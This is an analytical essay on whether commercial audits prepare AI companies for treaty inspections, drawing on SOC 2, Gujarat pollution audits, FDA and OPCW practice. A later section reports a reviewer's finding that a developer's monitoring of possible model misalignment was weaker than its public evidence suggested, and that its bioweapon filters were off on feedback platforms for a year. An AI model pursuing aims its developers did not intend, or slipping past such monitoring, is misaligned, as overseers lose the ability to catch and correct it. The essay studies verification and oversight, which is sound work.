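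Brundage and colleagues also see a shared system of audits as a foundation for a treaty. They assume that rival governments will not give each other deep access, and suggest that independent auditors could act as trusted go-betweens, so that an American company would not have to open its files to Chinese officials. But China would have to trust the auditors too, and the founding members of the main association of AI evaluators are all in the United States or Britain. Chinese rules on sending data abroad and American export controls could also keep foreign auditors out of both countries. Brundage and colleagues say they have not addressed the political and cultural difficulties of extending their system to China.

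Even a perfect level 4 audit covers only one company. The fourth hall belongs to that company, so the auditors have a good chance of finding it. But if a government built its own secret data center and staffed it with people from outside the audited companies, every developer in the country could pass a level 4 audit while the state was breaking the treaty.

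## The view that the comparison misleads

Some people conclude that audits are entirely the wrong model for treaty inspections, because a government could hide a data center outside the audited companies. They object to grouping the two, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) does when it makes "data centre audits and inspections" a single phase of its plan. They make five arguments, some much better than others.

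### Testing a list and searching for omissions

Critics of the comparison infer that a long run of clean audits is no evidence about what a search for undeclared activity would find, because auditors mostly test what is on a company's list, while inspectors also look for what is missing from it.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the verifier's job into four tasks: checking that declared AI models came from the training the developer describes, checking that those models have the properties the agreement requires, accounting for all the computing at known data centers, and making sure that nobody has a hidden data center or a large, scattered collection of chips. Audits of AI models already resemble the checks on declared models, but a SOC 2 examination has no procedure for finding a hidden data center.

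The best reply comes from nuclear inspectors, whose search includes an audit of the books. The IAEA's *Verification and other safeguards activities* likens nuclear accounting to a bank audit. The inspector checks a facility's books against the state's reports, then verifies that the material is there. The agency also uses other methods, such as comparing a building with its declared design, and runs almost 300 unattended monitoring systems.

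South Africa's case supports this reply. To judge whether the country's first declaration was complete, the IAEA needed old operating records and more cooperation than its standard agreement or even the Additional Protocol requires. A company with good records could greatly help such a search if it wanted to. Critics are right that a clean audit does not show that nothing is missing, but the skills behind it still help someone looking for omissions.

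### Taking the client's word

A SOC 2 auditor may use management's signed statements as part of her evidence, but a treaty inspector has to plan for the possibility that such statements are false. *Verification for International AI Governance* concentrates on checks that would work against a "covert adversary", a party that obeys the rules only where it might get caught breaking them. Critics of the comparison infer that methods developed for mostly honest clients will fail against a state that has decided to cheat.

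But inspectors also take a good deal on trust. According to the UK government's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016), OPCW inspectors know little or nothing about a plant before they arrive, so they rely on the company's briefing to learn how it works. They do not operate the equipment, and if they want a sample, the plant's staff take it while the inspectors watch. Financial auditors already have to look for fraud. Neither profession offers certainty. In 1988 George Shultz, then US secretary of state, defended the treaty on intermediate-range missiles by testifying that there is "no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification".

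The difference is clearer when the evidence is incomplete. A SOC 2 auditor can decline to give an opinion, but OPCW inspectors who cannot balance a plant's books because records are missing can report an "uncertainty", which casts suspicion on the whole country.

### Changing the auditor or the scope

A company can change its auditor or narrow the audit's scope from one year to the next, and it can end its internal checks even more easily. Sofi (2026) points out in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes* that Anthropic and OpenAI have been hiring weapons specialists to do work much like a treaty verifier's, but can overrule or dismiss them.

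A state cannot rewrite a treaty's inspection rules by itself. The OPCW uses algorithms to help choose which plants to visit, and the UK government tells companies that member states cannot refuse an inspection. Critics infer that a company's good behavior under an audit it could end is weak evidence of how it would behave under an inspection it could not end.

In practice, states have some of the same freedom. An inspector can take part in a visit only if the British government accepts them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member leave with three months' notice, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Companies, meanwhile, may have to explain a change of auditor to a large customer.

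Even so, a state usually faces worse consequences for leaving than a company does. Baker and colleagues note that other governments could presume that a state refusing to cooperate has broken the agreement, and that the treaty could make refusal itself a violation. A company that stops buying SOC 2 reports breaks no rule unless a contract requires them. This argument remains fairly strong despite the reply.

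### Who learns the results

SOC 2 reports are read mostly by customers and business partners, whom the company wants to reassure. The findings of a treaty inspection go to other governments, one of which may want the company's secrets for its own developers. Critics of the comparison infer that a company could have good reason to fear inspections even if it welcomes audits.

*Verification for International AI Governance* describes a trade-off between transparency and security, because a state has to reveal something to prove that it is complying. The trade-off is worse if the information is very sensitive, or if the check reveals a lot that is unrelated to the agreement. It is milder if the rival's spies already know most of what inspectors would see. Fear for trade secrets was among the American objections to random visits under a proposed biological weapons protocol, and it helped to prevent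 those inspections.

Defenders of the comparison can reply that inspectors need not leave with much company information. At the end of a British chemical inspection, officials make sure the inspectors' hard drives are blank and no documents leave without the company's full consent. Unauthorized disclosure is normally a crime in Britain. Companies also show secrets to potential rivals when they have a reason to. A company considering a merger may open its files to a "clean team", whose members stay out of decisions where the information would give them a conflict of interest.

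A treaty could also make the visits very narrow. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests that inspectors might only examine randomly chosen chips or racks, to see whether anyone has tampered with remote monitoring equipment. That would expose few secrets. But inspectors limited to selected racks in the declared halls would work much like auditors and would not get into the fourth hall. An AI treaty would have to allow either more exposure or a weaker search, unless new technology could prove compliance without revealing anything else.

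### What a bad finding costs

A company can usually recover from a qualified audit opinion. It fixes the problem, such as incorrect door permissions, explains it to customers and gets a clean report the next year. A finding that someone has broken a treaty implicates the host state, which could face sanctions or worse. Critics infer that companies and governments would be much more guarded with an inspector than with an auditor.

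Most treaty findings are nothing like that serious, however. The UK government explains how the OPCW classifies problems at chemical plants:

| OPCW marking | Typical cause | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Gather further information | A wrong address, owner or number of plants | The company usually corrects its next declaration |
| Issue requiring further attention | An undeclared plant, or badly wrong production figures | The company and government correct and resubmit the declaration |
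| Uncertainty | Missing records, or too little access to rule out banned chemicals | Other states may suspect a violation, and a British company may face prosecution |

In OPCW inspections, minor corrections are common and uncertainties are very rare. An undeclared plant can count as an error for the company and its government to correct, much as a company corrects an audit exception. The OPCW can be lenient about this because many plants could make something dangerous but never do. Inspectors under an AI treaty might be as lenient about a small data center that a company forgot to declare, but probably not about a hidden hall of 10,000 chips.

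Serious findings are also open to dispute. *Exposing Nuclear Non-Compliance* describes how Iran used the wording of inspectors' reports to argue that they had never found it in "non-compliance". It also argues that South Korea and Egypt had in effect been non-compliant too, and that the IAEA Board's handling of their cases added to the confusion. A host state with skilled lawyers and powerful allies may therefore escape some of the consequences of a serious finding.

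The argument about stakes is right for the worst cases, which an AI treaty would exist to catch. In those cases, the host government may tell the company what to say.

### Could audit habits do harm?

Critics can go further and say that audit experience might make an inspection go worse. Suppose the inspector at the imaginary data center asks an engineer how much power the three halls use. She gives only that figure, which is correct. She knows the building draws more because of a harmless cooling plant, but she learned in audit training to answer only the question asked. The inspector finds the extra power on the utility bill that evening and wonders why the engineer didn't mention it.

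Advice of this kind is common among organizations that expect visits from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). UCLA's *The FDA or OHRP Inspection* tells staff to answer honestly but not to volunteer information, and says that silence is fine. It also tells them to keep the inspector in a room with no other records and to bring only the documents requested. Washington State University's *Preparing For A Regulatory Inspection* (2022) recommends a "war room" with document runners and warns experts not to complain about the state of the equipment. UCSF's *During the FDA Inspection* tells staff who receive a broad request, such as one for all the emails sent on a certain day, to ask for time to check its scope and remove anything the agency has no right to see.

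These rules make sense for a company, because nervous employees guess and a wrong guess can take days to correct. But BIS advises chemical companies to do nearly the opposite and point out, without being asked, that a plant lacks the usual signs of weapons work. The UK government advises companies to cover equipment and restrict access sparingly, because doing so routinely "will cause suspicions" and lead to more requests for information.

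FDA investigators react similarly. Phil Pontikos told Medtech Insight that if companies want to play games, "we're going to dig deep" (*FDA Investigators Talk Quality Issues And Inspectional 'Games' Manufacturers Play*). His colleague Laureen Geniusz said that a long wait for a document can make investigators suspicious, and that a company storing its records in a cave in Pennsylvania should say so (Medtech Insight, *Want A Quick Inspection?*). In GEN (2005), a writer with 30 years' experience of the agency found that candor worked better than following lawyers' usual advice to say no more than the inspector asks.

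In a more extreme case, the FDA cited an Ontario drug manufacturer, Brands International Corporation, in December 2024 for limiting and delaying an inspection. According to FDA Law Blog's *FDA Inspections* (2025), the quality manager shoved and shouted at investigators for starting without him, and interrupted a supervisor to insist that only he could answer questions. Laboratory staff would not open a chamber where the company kept drug samples. Few companies would defend the manager's conduct, but having one person do all the talking is a normal part of preparing for an audit.

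Arms-control exercises suggest that inspectors' trust is fragile. In 2010 and 2011, the United States and Britain practiced verifying the dismantling of a nuclear warhead and found that participants' confidence in the process was easy to disrupt, according to FAS's *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*. *Exploring the Role of Trust in Verifying Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement* says complete confidence is probably impossible because hosts have to protect weapons secrets. Inspectors therefore have to judge how far to trust their hosts, which is harder when an escort seems evasive.

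So there is reasonable evidence that evasive behavior makes inspectors suspicious, but it is conjecture that audits teach companies to behave this way in treaty inspections. The FDA advice is about dealing with a regulator rather than a hired auditor, and nobody seems to have compared how audited and unaudited companies treat treaty inspectors.

Some evidence goes against this view. BIS helps companies plan their tours, so a rehearsed tour is unlikely to surprise an OPCW inspector. Britain receives about ten OPCW inspections a year, and the UK government cites companies' excellent preparation as a main reason most pass without incident. The imaginary company should probably keep its rehearsals and teach its engineers when to offer more than a short answer.

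### From accepting audits to accepting inspectors

The claim that companies would accept inspectors because they accept audits is weaker than the claim that audits prepare them for inspections. Brundage and colleagues observe that companies routinely share sensitive information with financial auditors, potential buyers, hackers hired to test their security, and product-testing laboratories. This is good evidence for their argument that AI audits are achievable.

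Companies' willingness to let outsiders in is poor evidence that they would accept a compulsory search by treaty inspectors. In each of these cases the company expects something in return, such as investment, a sale, better security or a product it can sell. It usually chooses the outsider, or at least negotiates the terms.

Audits alone also don't show whether a company accepts scrutiny in general. One company may have no objection to outsiders, while another tolerates them only when it controls what they see. Both will buy SOC 2 reports because their customers want them. To tell the two apart, an observer would have to see how they respond to scrutiny that is unwelcome and brings in no business.

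Anthropic's safety policy shows that a company may drop a burdensome promise that its rivals have not made. Earlier versions committed the company to pause development if it could not show that its safeguards were adequate. Sofi recounts that Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026, explaining that such promises do not work unless competitors make them too.

This gives supporters of a treaty a better argument than the comparison with audits does. A company might accept intrusive inspectors if its competitors had to accept them too, since no company would then be at a disadvantage for being honest. But that depends on whom the treaty covers and whether companies trust the inspectors to catch cheats.

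### Pushing the violator elsewhere

The main reply to the critics is that inspectors can make a hidden data center easier to find without going near it. Suppose they can enter every hall at the imaginary site and account for every chip. The fourth hall is then useless for a banned training run, so the violator has to build the warehouse in another province.

Cheating is much harder in the warehouse than in the fourth hall. The fourth hall shared a power connection, a cooling system, guards and engineers with three lawful halls, and nobody had to explain why chips were being delivered to a data center. The warehouse needs its own power, cooling, guards and engineers, as well as a supply of chips that does not show up as missing somewhere else. Any of these purchases can leave a record, and any new contractor could become a witness.

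Baker and colleagues list who would know about each kind of violation. A false declaration about an AI model would involve the researchers who worked on it, the officials who ordered it and perhaps some specialists who can fool the monitoring equipment. Secretly using a known data center would also involve the people who manage its computers. A hidden data center would also involve builders, maintenance and security workers, chip and energy suppliers, and finance, purchasing and legal staff. Interviews, spying and rewards for whistleblowers all work better when more people know.

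The chance that someone reports a violation could depend heavily on how many people know about it. If each of *n* people has the same independent chance *q* of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With *q* at 1%, a secret shared by 50 people has about a 39% chance of coming out within a year, and one shared by 300 has a 95% chance. If *q* is only 0.1%, the chance for 300 people falls to 26%.

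These values of *q* are invented, and a government would try hard to lower the real value. It could choose loyal people, threaten their families, and tell the builders they were working on a bank's computer center. Baker and colleagues accept that it is unclear how well whistleblower programs work, because that depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain.

If the reply is right, critics are wrong to treat checks at declared sites as irrelevant to undeclared ones. Good job logs and chip records make it harder to cheat where inspectors can look, and companies can learn to keep both through their work with auditors. The reply supports ordinary audits much less, because if the company can leave the fourth hall out of the scope, a violator can cheat there. Violators come under pressure to move to another site only when inspectors can go anywhere on the declared one.

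Moving elsewhere may also be easier for an AI developer than the single warehouse suggests. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that developers are getting better at spreading one training run across many data centers. A violator could then use several modest buildings, each with perhaps 5,000 chips, and none would stand out. They think secret data centers may be hard to detect, and would rather track the chips from the factory. Iraq's hidden nuclear sites went undetected until it lost a war. Pushing a violator to other sites therefore helps only if someone is looking for the traces it leaves there.

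### Authorities that search unwilling companies

Companies also face checks other than SOC 2 audits. Competition officials from the European Commission can arrive at a company without warning, copy its records, question its staff and seal its rooms. In 2008 the Commission fined E.ON, a German energy company, €38 million for a broken seal on a room where officials were keeping documents overnight.

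Tax authorities routinely look for omissions by comparing what people declare with what employers and banks report about them. The US Internal Revenue Service estimates that Americans misreport only about 1% of their wages, which employers also report, but more than half of the income that nobody else reports. The agency's success at finding undeclared income depends heavily on records that the taxpayer does not control, and so would a search for undeclared chips. Financial supervisors can also demand a bank's files without an invitation.

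A large technology company therefore has some experience of officials who doubt its word, look for what it left out and cannot be dismissed. This greatly weakens the arguments about omissions, trust and scope. Those arguments show that a SOC 2 audit differs greatly from a treaty inspection, but the work of tax and competition authorities falls somewhere between the two, so the difference is one of degree.

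Some private companies have even dealt with foreign officials before. The factory in Ontario had a strong reason to let the FDA investigators in, because the FDA can keep a company's drugs out of the American market if the company obstructs an inspection. Inspectors under an AI treaty might have similar leverage if governments made access to advanced chips depend on cooperation.

But all these authorities can call on their own state. Competition officials can ask the national police for help if a company locks them out, and the FDA can have shipments stopped at the American border. When the host state itself is hiding the data center, its police will keep the inspector out. The inspector can only report the refusal to other governments, which then have to decide what they are willing to do.

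## Does it matter who chooses, pays and limits the auditor?

Supporters of step-by-step strengthening want someone other than the company to choose and pay its auditor. Critics of the comparison see the company's control over its auditor as one of the main differences between an audit and an inspection. Both groups assume that this control changes what auditors report. Four economists tested that assumption on factories in Gujarat, India, and found a large effect.

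### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court set up yearly environmental audits for factories likely to pollute heavily. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes how they worked. Each factory hired and paid a certified audit firm, which visited for about a day in each of three seasons and measured air and water pollution. The firm sent its report to the factory and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

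The written rules looked strict. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years and could take on no more than 15 plants a year. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certification. A plant that filed no report risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity.

Nobody involved trusted the results, probably because many audits were too cheap to have been done properly. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a textile factory cost roughly 40,000. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or $200 to $300. At those prices, many auditors cannot have taken all the readings. An audit firm known for leniency could expect more business, and it saved money by skipping measurements.

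The researchers and the board then changed the arrangement for 233 of the study's 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions. The other 240 kept hiring their own auditors. In the new system, the researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor it had to use. They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, which covered the work and left a small profit.

Engineering colleges then repeated a random fifth of the readings. Their staff arrived unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year, the researchers also linked pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so average pay stayed the same.

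To check ordinary auditors' honesty, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants in the old system without warning the auditors. In 29% of cases, the auditor had falsely reported a reading within the legal limit, often just under it. For particulate matter, a harmful air pollutant, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit when the true figure was 59%, according to a summary by Duflo and colleagues.

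Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at the others. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, probably because the board saved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

In the first year, 9 of 42 audit firms worked under both systems, and in the second year 15 of 34 did. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself, they still found more truthful reports at the plants in the new system. The improvement therefore did not depend on replacing bad firms with good ones. An audit firm's reputation is weak protection if the same firm will report differently when the client is paying.

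The experiment gives good reason to believe that it matters who appoints and pays the auditor, but the effect may not be the same size for accounting firms and cloud companies. Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other industries or countries.

### How close this comes to a treaty inspectorate

Under the new system, Gujarat's plants had about as little control over their auditors as a chemical plant has over OPCW inspectors. They did not choose the auditors, negotiate their fee or decide whether they came back. But the board, unlike an international inspectorate, could punish a plant directly.

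The new system also kept one weakness of an ordinary audit. Auditors in both groups arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its filters properly on the day and switch them off afterwards. An honest auditor could then take an accurate reading on an unusually clean day. Only the colleges' repeat visits were unannounced.

The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. They have some nonexperimental evidence that the accuracy bonuses helped on their own. They also explain why the changes depend on each other. Without repeat checks, a plant could bribe the auditor on top of paying the official fee. Without random assignment, auditors would still want a reputation for leniency, because plants would choose whom to rehire. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee were too low to pay for the measurements. A government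 that adopted only central payment would therefore have no basis for expecting an 80% drop in false reports.

Repeat checks are also more likely to catch an auditor who fakes many readings than one who fakes a single reading. If the colleges repeat each reading with a chance of one in five, the chance that they repeat at least one of *k* faked readings is 1 − 0.8<sup>*k*</sup>. That is 89% for ten fakes, 67% for five and 20% for one. Under a treaty, a violator might need to corrupt only one report, so an inspectorate would have to check its most important findings every time.

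### The Delve allegations

In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused Delve, whose software helps clients obtain SOC 2 reports, of something similar to what Gujarat's cheapest auditors did. The writer, who uses the name DeepDelver, made the accusation in a Substack post titled *Delve* and claims to work for one of the company's clients. According to the post, a few hundred clients had received an email saying that a publicly accessible spreadsheet had exposed their audit reports, and that the reports were fraudulent.

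The spreadsheet linked to hundreds of confidential draft reports. DeepDelver's analysis found that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports used identical templates, according to Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal*. The analysis also alleged that test results and auditors' conclusions were complete before clients had supplied a description of their company or any evidence. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) adds that some conclusions were allegedly written before the period they covered had ended. Some drafts allegedly rated controls as effective despite missing evidence, for example about who had access to the client's systems.

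Delve denied the claims. It said it does not issue compliance reports and that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions. It also denied supplying clients with ready-made evidence and described the material as standard templates.

The identical templates are weak evidence of fraud by themselves. Small software companies often rent the same cloud services and use the same controls, so honest reports on them could share most of their wording. Conclusions written in advance are much more serious, because the auditor's opinion in a type 2 report covers the whole period. The leaked reports were drafts, so their significance depends on what the auditors did before signing. Delve's explanation could be true if the auditors tested each client's controls and corrected the text, but the reports were worthless if they signed the drafts more or less unchanged.

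In *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How*, published in May, Chio (2026) still called the claims allegations. Chio runs Coverbase, a company with its own views on how customers should check suppliers. Captain Compliance also reports Delve's exit from Y Combinator, a startup investment program, but the exit does not establish what happened in the audits. According to the legal blog Workplace Privacy Report, nobody can tell how common such practices are, but they are probably not the norm.

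The case is still an allegation, but it shows why this kind of failure is hard to notice. A customer who reads one report has no reason to suspect that hundreds of others contain the same sentences. DeepDelver could see the pattern only because of the leak. To address this problem, the AICPA advises reviewers to compare several of a firm's SOC 2 engagements, and comparing five might have been enough to raise questions here.

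If the allegations are true, the auditors never looked for problems, rather than finding some and hiding them. Paying such auditors from a central fund would not help much unless somebody also checked that they had done the work.

### An invited reviewer at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has no shareholders and does some of its work for AI companies without pay, but companies can still influence what it publishes. In September 2026, METR (2026) evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 model under an unpaid agreement. Anthropic supplied much of the evidence, including scores on 212 benchmarks and answers to a questionnaire. METR wrote the first draft of the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text.

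METR's October review of Anthropic's August risk report is a better test, because METR was judging the company's own argument. The report covered, among other things, the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, or AI systems pursuing aims their developers did not intend. Anthropic rated this risk low, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

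Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of the report, which includes material that Anthropic withheld from the public. They describe their review as relatively lightweight. Under Anthropic's terms, the company could redact any part of the review or veto its publication, but it did neither. METR made minor changes after the company commented, but did not change any conclusions.

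In their review, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They thought the company's evidence fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment, and that its methods might not reveal a higher risk. Examples in the internal version also convinced them that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

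METR had already criticized Anthropic in May, when it published its view that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of AI automating research (METR, 2026). Anthropic kept working with METR and later gave it more access. An invited reviewer can therefore publish an unwelcome opinion and keep its role, at least at a company that wants a reputation for openness. But a company with a veto can block the most critical reviews, so the published reviews may be more favorable than the full set.

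Jurkovic and colleagues also had to rely on Anthropic to put the important facts in the report. The August report did disclose a serious gap, which The Next Web describes. Anthropic runs filters that stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Between May 2025 and April 2026, the filters did not run on the platforms it uses to collect human feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access and had around 133 million exchanges with the models.

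An auditor who tested the filters only on Anthropic's public service could have found them working perfectly and missed all of this. Like the fourth hall, the gap was outside the test, in another route to the models. METR could learn of it from the report because Anthropic had found it and written it down. A reviewer who reads only the company's report cannot discover a gap that the company missed or chose to leave out.

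### More access, fewer published details

On October 15, five days before that review came out, Anthropic announced better terms. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) says that a METR team has begun to receive access similar to an employee's. A Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), says that the team's six members have company hardware and a place to work, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

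METR already had much fuller access for a different study, of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. From August 12 to October 29, it received test scores for unreleased models and internal data on their training, and it interviewed researchers (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR did not ask to use the unreleased models.

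The extra access made a difference. According to Brinsa, the public version of Anthropic's August report described the speedup from AI as significant but less than twofold. The private version put the central estimate just below two and called it more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

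METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so the public could not see it. Anthropic explained that the details could help other developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted material. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. METR said that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal", according to Brinsa.

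The light review was published without redactions, but redactions removed most of the best evidence from the deeper one. That is unsurprising, because a reviewer who sees more of a company's secrets has more material that the company wants to withhold. Such redaction is a serious problem for a treaty. American readers may trust METR's summary, but the Chinese government would probably want to see the evidence or send someone it trusted to examine it.

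Some critics doubt METR's independence. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) points out that METR has acknowledged strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic can also revoke any authority METR has over it.

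METR's criticism of two successive risk reports counts against the charge that it is too close to Anthropic to speak up. The point about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic says its evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally, but METR cannot assess Anthropic's internal models without data that the company chooses to supply. Because METR's influence comes from what it is allowed to see, losing access could hurt it as much as losing a fee.

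### Which remedy fixes which failure

Central payment would have done nothing about the filters that did not run on Anthropic's feedback platforms, because no fee was involved. The usual proposals for making auditors more reliable address different failures:

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Central payment | The auditor softens findings to keep the client's business | The auditor takes a bribe or depends on the client for access |
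| Random assignment | The company shops for a lenient auditor | The auditor lacks the right skills or skips the work |
| Rotation | The auditor grows too close to the client | The company chooses a lenient successor |
| An inspector of auditors | The auditor fakes or skips tests | The inspector checks only what the audit covered |
| An adverse finding after refusal | The company withholds evidence without paying a price | Nobody knows that the evidence exists, so nobody asks for it |

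Credit ratings, like the Gujarat experiment, provide some evidence on whether it matters who pays. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Strobl and Xia, who compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake. The central fund in Gujarat was raised for the study, so the experiment does not show who would keep paying. An industry levy for AI audits would need a body to collect it, and AI companies would lobby that body over how to spend the money.

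Assigning auditors at random is easier when many firms can do the same job. Gujarat's auditors used standard methods to measure a fixed list of pollutants, and dozens of firms were certified. There are few AI evaluators, and they specialize. Choosing randomly among three qualified teams would still stop a company from picking the friendliest one, but it might send biologists to judge a company's computing records.

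Rotation looks weak on this evidence. Gujarat already barred firms from auditing a plant for more than three years in a row, but false reports were still common. The limit may have prevented something worse, but a plant that had to change auditors could simply hire another cheap one. In 2002, when Congress was tightening the rules for company auditors, three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission supported compulsory rotation, but it did not become law. Rotation also loses what auditors have learned about a company. METR's May review drew on private information that Anthropic had shared for an earlier review, and a new team would not have had it.

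People who check auditors can read the auditors' files or repeat their measurements. Reading files costs less, and it can expose identical tests or impossible dates, as in the Delve allegations. But an auditor who invents believable and varied numbers will pass. In Gujarat, colleges went back to the factory and measured again, which makes invented numbers much harder to pass off. An AI inspectorate could likewise retest a stored model or recount chips. It could not repeat a check on job logs that the company had since deleted, so the treaty would need to require companies to keep them.

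Adverse findings after a refusal are useful only if honest companies rarely refuse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an auditor asks each of 100 companies for a sensitive file, and 5 of them are hiding something. Four of the 5 refuse, and so do 10 of the 95 honest companies, because the file contains trade secrets. Only 4 of the 14 refusals, or 29%, come from companies with something to hide. If companies could show the file in a protected form, and only one honest company still refused, that share would rise to 4 of 5, or 80%. A rule against refusal therefore needs something like managed access beside it.

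The auditor also has to be willing to use the rule. An auditor who fears losing the client will be tempted to accept a poor excuse, so adverse findings depend on first fixing how auditors are paid and appointed. METR's right to disclose redactions is a mild version of the same remedy. Disclosure warns readers that something is missing, but the company risks only its reputation.

### Who is on the list

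Gujarat already had a harsh penalty for plants that filed no audit, but many still did not file. In the first year, 70% of the plants in the new system submitted reports, compared with 74% of the others. In the second year, the figures were 70% and 64%. Neither difference is statistically significant. Some of the plants that did not file had closed or changed their products, some disputed that the rules applied to them, and others risked the penalty.

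The board did not have a definitive list of the plants that needed an audit. The researchers began with 2,771 small and medium-sized plants that the board had classed as potentially heavy polluters. From the available data, they picked out 633 that seemed to qualify, then removed 160 after collecting more detail. A plant unknown to the board could not have entered the experiment.

Changing who chose and paid the auditors made them far more honest about the plants they visited, but it did not bring more plants into the system. An auditor neither chosen nor paid by the imaginary data center company would have no reason to keep quiet about the fourth hall, if she had the right to enter it. She would still not find the warehouse in another province, because it would not be on her list of sites.

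## How the chemical and drug industries responded to treaty inspection

The American chemical and drug industries responded very differently to treaty inspection, even though US government inspectors had been visiting both long before anyone proposed foreign inspections under a weapons treaty. Chemical companies helped write the inspection rules of the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) and campaigned for the treaty. The main association of drug companies opposed routine visits under a similar proposed agreement on biological weapons, which the US government rejected in 2001. The earlier US government visits were compulsory, and companies could not choose the inspector or which areas to show, so these visits should have prepared both industries for treaty inspection better than any audit they could buy.

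### How the chemical industry came to support inspections

Arms-control treaties before the CWC had rarely affected private companies, apart from a few such as missile manufacturers (Office of Technology Assessment, *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, 1993). In 1978 US negotiators invited the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's leading trade body, to advise them. Will Carpenter, a Monsanto executive, represented the association until 1994. Tucker's *Strengthening the BWC* (1998) says this work built trust on both sides over several years. Trade associations in Australia, Western Europe and Japan also advised their own governments.

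American companies had most influence on the rules for confidentiality and managed access, the negotiated limits on what inspectors see. The Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA) then gave the treaty its "unqualified support", which Tucker considers crucial to the Senate's later approval.

While governments were negotiating the rules, they ran more than 40 trial inspections at military and civilian sites. American chemical plants hosted seven trials, according to *Resuscitating the Bioweapons Ban* (2004), a report that CSIS, a Washington research institute, wrote with 14 industry veterans, including Carpenter. The trials persuaded the industry that inspectors could do their work without learning trade secrets. Plants that agree to host a trial may be better run than most, but the first real inspections gave similar results.

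The chemical industry also stood to gain from inspections. Some companies had past links to weapons programs, and outsiders knew that a chemical plant could make poison gas as well as fertilizer. CSIS says the industry's leaders expected their companies to remain under suspicion until treaty inspectors cleared them. An auditor hired by the company could not have removed that suspicion, though a SOC 2 report from one can settle a customer's questions about security.

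American businesses did not all support the treaty. *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*, a fact sheet from the ratification campaign, lists as supporters the Chemical Manufacturers Association's 193 companies, which had more than 90% of the country's capacity to produce basic chemicals, and an association of mostly small manufacturers. But the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, the record of a 1997 hearing, opens with a warning that the treaty would bring unconstitutional inspections and let foreign competitors spy on American companies.

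The fact sheet also lists the two main drug and biotechnology trade associations as supporters of ratification. Drug companies therefore did not object to weapons treaties in general, or even to one with routine inspections of private plants.

### The first seven companies

Once the CWC was in force, its inspectors began visiting American companies. GAO's *Arms Control* (2000) reports on the first seven. The companies had worried about bad publicity, cost and, most of all, trade secrets. All seven were satisfied that they had protected their secrets, by screening documents and covering equipment. Most had tried to keep the visit quiet, though one wanted to publicize it, and none thought that it had harmed their reputation.

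Companies reported costs of about $6,000 to $107,000, compared with a Commerce Department estimate of $54,000 for a typical inspection. Some companies included the cost of shutting down a production line or hiring lawyers and others did not, so the figures are weak evidence of which companies were better prepared.

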